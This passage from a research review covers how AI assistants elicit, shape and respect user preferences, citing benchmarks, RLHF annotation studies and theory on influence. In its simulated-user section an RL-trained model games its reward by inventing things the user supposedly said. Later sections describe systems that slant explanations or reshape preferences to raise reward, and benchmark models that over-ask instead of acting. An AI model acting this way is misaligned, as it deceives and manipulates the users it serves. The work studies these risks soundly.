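The policy that is best on average can be very bad for a minority. If 95% of users are of one type and there are ten preferences, the assistant should ask nothing and assume that everyone belongs to the majority. Expected utility is then 9 for majority users and 1 for minority users. A single question would not help, because a user who gives the minority's answer is still more likely to be an unusual member of the majority. With two questions, the minority's expected utility rises to 6.0, but the majority's falls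 to 7.1. Park and colleagues conclude that an assistant should ask more questions if its designer cares about inequality between users.

An assistant can also skip a question because the answer would not change what it does. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this. In one type of task, a group is choosing an apartment and one of its preferences is unknown. If the same apartment is best whatever that preference is, the model should choose it. If the best apartment depends on the missing preference, the model should ask. If no apartment meets the requirements, the model should propose relaxing a requirement.

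In half of the benchmark's 4,320 tasks, the model should act at once, and in the other half it should ask or propose a change. GPT-6-Astra made the right decision in 93% of all tasks. It failed to act in about 14% of the tasks where it should have, which accounted for 303 of its 321 errors, and made the wrong decision in less than 1% of the others. Claude-5-Sonnet had the same tendency, with 468 of its 551 errors in tasks where it should have acted.

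Much of this seems to depend on the prompt. In a related test, Li and colleagues gave the models pairs of similar tasks in which only one task required a question or a change. GPT-6-Astra got both right in 77% of pairs with the original instructions, and in 98% when the instructions specified what each kind of response had to contain. So the model can usually identify whether it needs to ask, but does not always do so.

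If one action is best under every possible preference, asking has no expected value of information, so the benchmark correctly counts the question as unnecessary. But a question is not always worth asking when the best action depends on the missing preference. The benchmark requires it even if one answer is very unlikely and a mistake would hardly matter. A real assistant should weigh the probability and severity of a mistake against the trouble of asking, as in the example of the folder of old drafts.

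VISTA stops asking questions when the best remaining question has less than a set fraction of the value that the best first question had for that person. This rule adapts to each user and doesn't require a penalty for each question or a list of possible actions. In the World Values Survey, continuing to ten questions brought no significant improvement. But because the threshold is relative, VISTA may keep asking questions that reveal little if even the first one reveals little. Xu and colleagues suggest that a future version could check how well someone's answers fit the usual patterns and ask more questions if they fit poorly.

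### Simulated users

The studies of 2023 and 2024 questioned people, but most later ones used language models as respondents. Simulated users are cheap, and the researcher knows their true preferences, but they also make the assumption of a fixed θ true by design. Choudhury and colleagues generated their film personas with instructions to produce a "comprehensive, stable, and representative" profile. The model playing the user then answered each question without seeing its earlier answers, so it could not try to be consistent with them or change its mind during the conversation.

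Choudhury and colleagues found that in 20 Questions, BED-LLM usually did worse if it took the earlier conversation into account when predicting the next answer. That makes sense when the respondent has no memory. But people remember what they have said, and one answer can affect the next, so a questioner designed for people might need to take the earlier conversation into account.

Bose and colleagues' simulated users answered briefly and volunteered nothing, as people often do with chatbots. They say the benchmark they used checked its simulated users against human judgments, but acknowledge that real users have noisier, less consistent preferences that may change. They leave open how to help users form preferences they have not yet considered.

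With more talkative simulated users, the model trained by reinforcement learning cheated by making up things the user had supposedly said earlier. The simulated user accepted these claims. A real person might object, although the choice blindness experiments suggest that many would not.

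## 2024 to 2026: assistants for people who have not yet formed a preference

Unlike simulated users, real people sometimes answer without having formed a preference, and developers train language models on those answers. Ghafouri and colleagues applied the psychology of constructed preferences to AI training. They reanalysed two public collections of ratings to see how often people contradicted themselves.

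### One greeting, three scores

They sort responses into four kinds. Two come from the older psychology: non-attitudes, where the person has no preference to report, and constructed preferences. The third kind is a measurement artefact, which comes from a fault in the process, such as an annotator misreading the task. The fourth is a genuine preference, which stays much the same no matter how or when one asks. To tell these apart, they suggest repeating the question later, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, or asking other questions about the same value. Most RLHF datasets don't allow such checks, because annotators rarely rate the same reply twice.

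In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, the researchers found 44 cases in which one person scored the same reply to the same prompt differently, by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

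These shares cover only large contradictions, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification also depends on how the researchers judge the content. They treat a contradiction about a greeting as a non-attitude because nobody seems to have a reason for a preference about a greeting. They acknowledge that non-attitudes and constructed preferences overlap.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording. People's scores for the two versions differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases, and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed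 for 18.6% of prompts.

### Missing or only noisy?

People who do have a preference can still contradict themselves by a large margin. Suppose an annotator's scores average 60 for one reply and 40 for another, and each score varies around its average with a standard deviation of 20. Two scores for the same reply will then differ by at least 15 points about 60% of the time. Yet this annotator scores the better reply higher 76% of the time, which gives a response model plenty of information about the preference.

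The annotator who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have thought it was fine each time but had no fixed idea what number "fine" deserves. The students who took their prices from their social security numbers had a similar problem. Asking the annotator several times to choose between the greeting and a rude reply would show whether they had a preference that the scores hid.

The results on harm are just as hard to interpret. Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the pooled judgments more lenient, whereas ordinary noise would cancel out. Missing opinions could have this effect, since someone who answers at random averages about 50, which is low for a clearly dangerous prompt. But the scale could produce the same pattern. Someone who scores everything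 above 90 can never give two scores 15 points apart, so a strict annotator looks consistent even if they barely read the prompts. In that case, some verdicts change because the filter removes lenient people from the vote.

The contradictions persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, which the researchers offer as evidence against the simpler explanation of carelessness. They concede that many judgments of quality probably rest on stable preferences and that more elaborate noise models could in principle accommodate the inconsistencies, although they think the four kinds of response need different treatment. They leave open how common the problem is in other datasets and whether filtering would improve a reward model. Consistency checks also cannot detect when one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean supportive. Still, even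 a small set of repeated questions would give developers some evidence that most datasets now lack.

### Asking, showing and explaining

A better question may not help a person who has no preference yet. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread. Asking what lug depth they want is pointless until they learn that it affects which ground they can walk on safely.

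Their model, CoPref, borrows three categories from information economics. Shoppers can state a preference about a "search" feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They can judge an "experience" feature only after seeing examples. A "credence" feature, such as the difference between two fabrics, requires an explanation. At each turn t, the shopper has a preference state Sₜ, the set of features on which they have formed a preference. It starts small and grows by

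$$S_{t+1}=S_t\cup\{\text{features that the assistant's message unlocks}\}.$$

A question unlocks only search features, examples unlock search and experience features, and an explanation unlocks search and credence features. At the end, the shopper judges the recommendations using only the features in the shopper's final state.

To check these categories, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% of participants had features of all three kinds. Requests for examples led to a stated preference 85% of the time, and requests for explanations did so 75% of the time. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so an assistant can't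 rely on a fixed list of features to explain.

The study shows that people who ask for help can usually answer afterwards. It does not show whether they would give the same answer a week later, or whether a different explanation would have led to a different answer. The researchers counted anything a participant wrote after seeing the examples or explanation as a preference. They counted "I don't care" as a settled preference if it came first, but not if it came after an explanation. Yet learning what a yoke panel is may be what convinces someone that they don't care about it.

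### Recognising what one could not name

Writers revising a draft with a language model may similarly sense that something is wrong with the tone without knowing what to ask for. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) proposes qualities the writer could change. It has a model write 30 versions of a text and finds the main ways in which the model's internal activity varies between them. A second model gives each of these a label, such as "Formality", and the writer adjusts them with sliders.

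Sixteen people revised the same texts both with the sliders and by typing instructions. All 16 agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have thought to request the same changes. Each task took them 3.2 minutes with the sliders, compared with 5.7 minutes with typed instructions.

Participants wrote down what they wanted to change before they saw the sliders, which gives some idea of where their preferences came from. One asked for "more seriousness" and recognised "Formality" as what they meant, so that person lacked only the word. Another was unsure what to ask for and then picked "Vividness" and "Sensory". That person may already have had the taste, or the labels may have suggested it. The study did not check whether it lasted.

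When asked which interface they would use for their own writing, participants split eight to eight, and some of those who preferred typing valued the freedom to explain exactly what they wanted. The experiment also gave people new ideas and a new control at the same time, so it could not separate their effects. In a small follow-up, eight other people judged only the labels and called 29% of the discovered ones useful and unexpected, compared with 17% of those a language model had simply suggested. So the discovery step probably adds something, but the study does not show how much.

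### A shopping test

Saracay and colleagues also built a benchmark, CoShop, in which a language model assists a simulated shopper who follows CoPref. There are 100 shoppers for each of three catalogues: clothes from H&M, films from MovieLens and books from Goodreads. Each shopper is based on a real customer, and the target is the last item that customer bought or rated highly. The assistant talks with the shopper for up to five turns, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, and the assistant succeeds only if it is the target.

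| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Searching was rarely the main difficulty. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received all the shopper's preferences at the start, it succeeded 94.3% of the time, compared with an average of 27.6% in the benchmark. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when a question was enough to elicit the shopper's preference about any feature, and 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations. GPT-5.2 included the target among its five recommended items of clothing 65% of the time, but some shoppers had not learned enough to recognise it.

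GPT-4.1 mini, one of the smaller models, did best on films and books. It also developed the largest share of the shoppers' preferences, though never more than 54% on average. GPT-5.2 often ended the conversation early, and in a fifth of its questions it asked shoppers to confirm things they had already said. No model explained technical features unprompted, although the prompt included a summary of the theory. GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced the models' descriptions of example items with complete ones.

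All five models are older than today's leading ones, which may do better. A more basic limitation is that the benchmark still has a hidden target. Whatever the assistant explains, the shopper ends up wanting the target's value and never changes their mind, so a biased explanation would work just as well as a fair one. A customer who bought a sweater with a yoke panel becomes a shopper who wants a yoke panel, even if the real customer never noticed it. CoPref therefore describes people who discover a preference they already had in some sense, like the shopper who has to sleep on a pillow to find out whether it suits them.

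### Why a one-step learner never explains

Expected information gain, as normally used, assigns no value to explanations. Suppose a shopper doesn't yet know what lugs are, and deep and shallow lugs are equally likely to suit them. If the assistant asks about lug depth, the shopper will say "I don't know" whichever depth would suit them, so the question yields 0 bits. Explaining lugs also yields 0 bits, because the shopper doesn't say anything about themselves. But if the shopper understands the explanation and then answers without error, the same question yields 1 bit.

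Suppose the assistant could also ask about colour, where it is already 90% sure of the answer. That question yields 0.469 bits. A learner that looks two steps ahead scores each action a by

$$V_2(a)=\mathrm{EIG}(a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_b \mathrm{EIG}(b\mid a)\Big],$$

where b is the next action and the average is over what might happen after a.

| First action | Bits now | Bits from the best next action | Total |
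|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about lug depth | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Ask about colour | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Explain lug depth | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The one-step learner asks about colour and then stops, because every remaining action scores zero. The two-step learner explains instead. If explanations work only three times in four, as in the sweater study, the total for explaining falls to 0.75 bits, which is still the highest of the three.

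Looking one step ahead can be optimal when every question can provide its full information immediately. Here the useful question provides no information until the assistant has taught the shopper something. If the shopper also had to learn about types of terrain before the explanation made sense, the assistant would have to look three steps ahead. A designer can avoid some of this planning by treating an explanation and the question that follows it as a single action.

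The models in CoShop did not calculate information gain, so this is not necessarily why they failed to explain. A learner that calculated it one step at a time would fail in the same way.

### Less uncertainty by changing the person

An assistant that helps someone form a preference can also influence which preference forms. Suppose half of shoppers want deep lugs after a balanced explanation, but 90% do after a slanted one. Before asking any questions, the assistant has 1 bit of uncertainty about what a shopper will want after the balanced explanation and 0.469 bits after the slanted one. If its goal is to minimize its final uncertainty and each question carries a penalty, its best strategy is to slant the explanation and skip the question.

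Rewarding the assistant for the information in people's answers would remove this incentive, since an answer provides 1 bit after the balanced explanation and only 0.469 bits after the slanted one. But it would also give the assistant an incentive to unsettle people who already knew what they wanted and then ask them what they had decided. The two goals differ only when the assistant can change θ, because if θ is fixed, the information in the answers equals the fall in uncertainty.

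### When preferences change

People also change their minds on their own. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to work out whether her preference has changed, and then decide which instruction to follow.

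To handle the first problem, a learner needs a model of how preferences change. Suppose two learners each assign a 99% probability to a user preferring A to B, and users answer correctly nine times in ten. If the first learner assumes that preferences never change, asking again would yield only 0.02 bits. If the second assumes a 5% chance that the preference reverses between one conversation and the next, its probability for A falls to 67% after ten conversations without a question, and asking again would yield 0.48 bits. If the user then answers "B", the first learner still assigns a 92% probability to A, while the second assigns 82% to B.

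Experiments have not yet tested whether language models keep up with a user whose preferences change. CoPref assumes that a preference stays the same once it has formed, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows how preferences change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) lists learning how preferences evolve as future work.

### Whose judgment should count?

Even a perfect model of how Alice changes would not show which Alice to serve. Carroll and colleagues study this with a model in which θ is part of the changing state of the world:

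$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1})\sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

The machine's action aₜ can therefore change both the situation s and the reward function the person will use to judge it. Designers must choose which reward function they should use to judge each action.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. If doing nothing scores 0 and each exposure is scored by Bob's rating at the time, n exposures score 100(n − 2), so converting him scores higher than doing nothing from the third exposure on. More generally, the researchers prove that if changing a person permanently would lead to a higher average reward, a system that plans far enough ahead will do it, however much reward it loses at first.

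They compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment counts, and find a flaw in each:

| Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores any objections they had before they changed |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early views, even unhealthy ones |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people develop further than that |
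| The person at each moment, if the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| The person now, with no regard for the future | Still rewards quick influence such as clickbait |
| One version of the person, which the designer picks | Someone has to justify the choice |
| Every version the person could become, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Often permits only inaction |

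Several of these rules resemble existing methods. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time use something like the first rule. Standard RLHF is closest to the second, because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Learning a reward function and then optimising it can amount to the third.

The third rule still leaves a machine with reason to change people. The researchers adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that serves his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

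Teaching someone a difficult idea and manipulating them can both take many steps, and a system that plans only one step ahead can do neither. The two-step learner that explains lug depth can also work out the benefits of a slanted explanation. But a system that plans further ahead may avoid clickbait because it can predict that users will stop trusting it. So designers can't prevent unwanted influence just by limiting how far ahead a system plans.

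These examples are small and invented, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

### Standards for acceptable influence

Under the strictest standard that Carroll and colleagues propose, the last in the table, the system may act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, that rules out every action. Kanwal and Tran object that this standard would probably lead to inaction in most real situations, and they propose five limits instead. A system should not set people's immediate wants against their deeper values, leave them regretting the outcome, change them too much or too fast, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep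 their options open.

The limit on how much a system may change people is the easiest to write down. At each step, it compares people's average preferences under the system, π, with those under a baseline, π₀:

$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \Delta_t\le\delta,\qquad \sum_t\Delta_t\le B.$$

Here d measures distance, δ limits the change at each step and B limits the total. Suppose θ is 1 for a shopper who wants deep lugs and 0 for one who wants shallow lugs. The baseline is a shop assistant who gives a balanced explanation. The average θ is 0.9 after the slanted explanation and 0.5 after the balanced one, a distance of 0.4. But a system that slanted half its explanations towards deep lugs and half towards shallow ones would have a distance of 0, although it swayed many shoppers. Comparing whole distributions of θ for each kind of explanation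 would reveal this influence. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of distance, limits and baseline open.

Asking people afterwards whether they approve does not protect them against a system that can change what they approve of. In another version of Alice's story, the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health makes her happier than encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up content. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) goes further and describes a hypothetical system that changes users' views of what counts as manipulation, so that they might accept covert influence as legitimate persuasion.

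*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that a factually correct, balanced response can still steer people towards whatever benefits the seller. A shop that earns more from boots with deep lugs could explain lug depth accurately and never mention width. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours learning each user's preferences, but warns that systems that do this could gradually shift those preferences in commercially or politically useful directions.

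*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper from research on robots, offers a more practical standard, under which influence may be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. This works well for the boots. The shopper has no view on lug depth but came to the conversation wanting to avoid slipping, so an assistant can explain how lug depth affects grip and let the shopper draw the conclusion. The standard works less well for someone who asks whether to change career, because the conversation may also shape the goals they will use to judge the advice.

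In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that argues for a position and tries to sway users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions.

### Handing over the decision

Many people ask a language model to decide for them. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) calls this oracle use, because the user treats the model as an authority on a personal question. Asking "What should my fitness goals be?" is oracle use, but asking for ways to identify those goals is not. The term also covers asking a model to judge the user's behaviour, interpret someone's feelings or decide what to say in a message.

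The researchers analysed 140,834 messages that 52 Americans sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. Oracle use made up a growing share of these messages. The participants were regular users who already brought personal questions to AI, so the trend may not apply to everyone.

The participants also misjudged their own habits. Asking the model to make a decision was the most common type of personal request in their messages but came fourth in their own estimates, and 12 of the 52 correctly identified their most frequent type. After seeing the analysis, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, while 25 thought their use was about right. Six leaned towards having an AI tell them what to do, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 24 wanted an equal balance.

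In an experiment, 520 people discussed a decision with a partner they believed was either an AI or another person. Oracle requests made up 20% of messages to the AI and 11% of messages to the supposed person. All the partners were language models, but some were playing a human, so differences in style may explain part of the gap.

Over three weeks, 1,015 people used a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them or a balanced one. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the agreeing chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The difference is small, but it suggests that developers can also affect how often people make these requests.

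A user who asks a model to choose their fitness goals gives it little evidence about what they want. If the user then follows the model's plan, a learner that treats the user's choices as evidence of θ will attribute to the user a preference that came from the model.

Cheng and colleagues found that models gave fewer ready-made decisions and judgments when the prompt said the user wanted to work the matter out alone. They also trained four open models to respond this way and asked 200 people to compare the new responses with the originals. People preferred the original, more directive responses, but chose the new ones when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. Developers who ask annotators only which response they prefer may therefore be training models to decide for people.
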